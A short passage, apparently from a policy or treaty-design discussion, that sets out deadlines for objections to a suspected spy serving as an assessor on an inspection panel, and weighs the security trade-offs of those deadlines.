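Under the two-day limit proposed earlier for objections during the panel's work, the state could have 24 hours to show its evidence to the third-state committee, and the committee another 24 to decide whether to suspend the assessor. If the state missed its deadline, the assessor would carry on. The panel could extend its 21 days once, by no more than three days, however many accusations it received. If someone made a new accusation too late for a retest, the panel would report on time and a second panel could review the accused assessor's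 work afterwards.

These deadlines might let a real spy keep her seat because the state that identified her could not expose its informant. But by the seventeenth day she would already have read most of the transcripts, so suspending her would protect few secrets. She could still cast a dishonest vote, though a second panel could correct that later.
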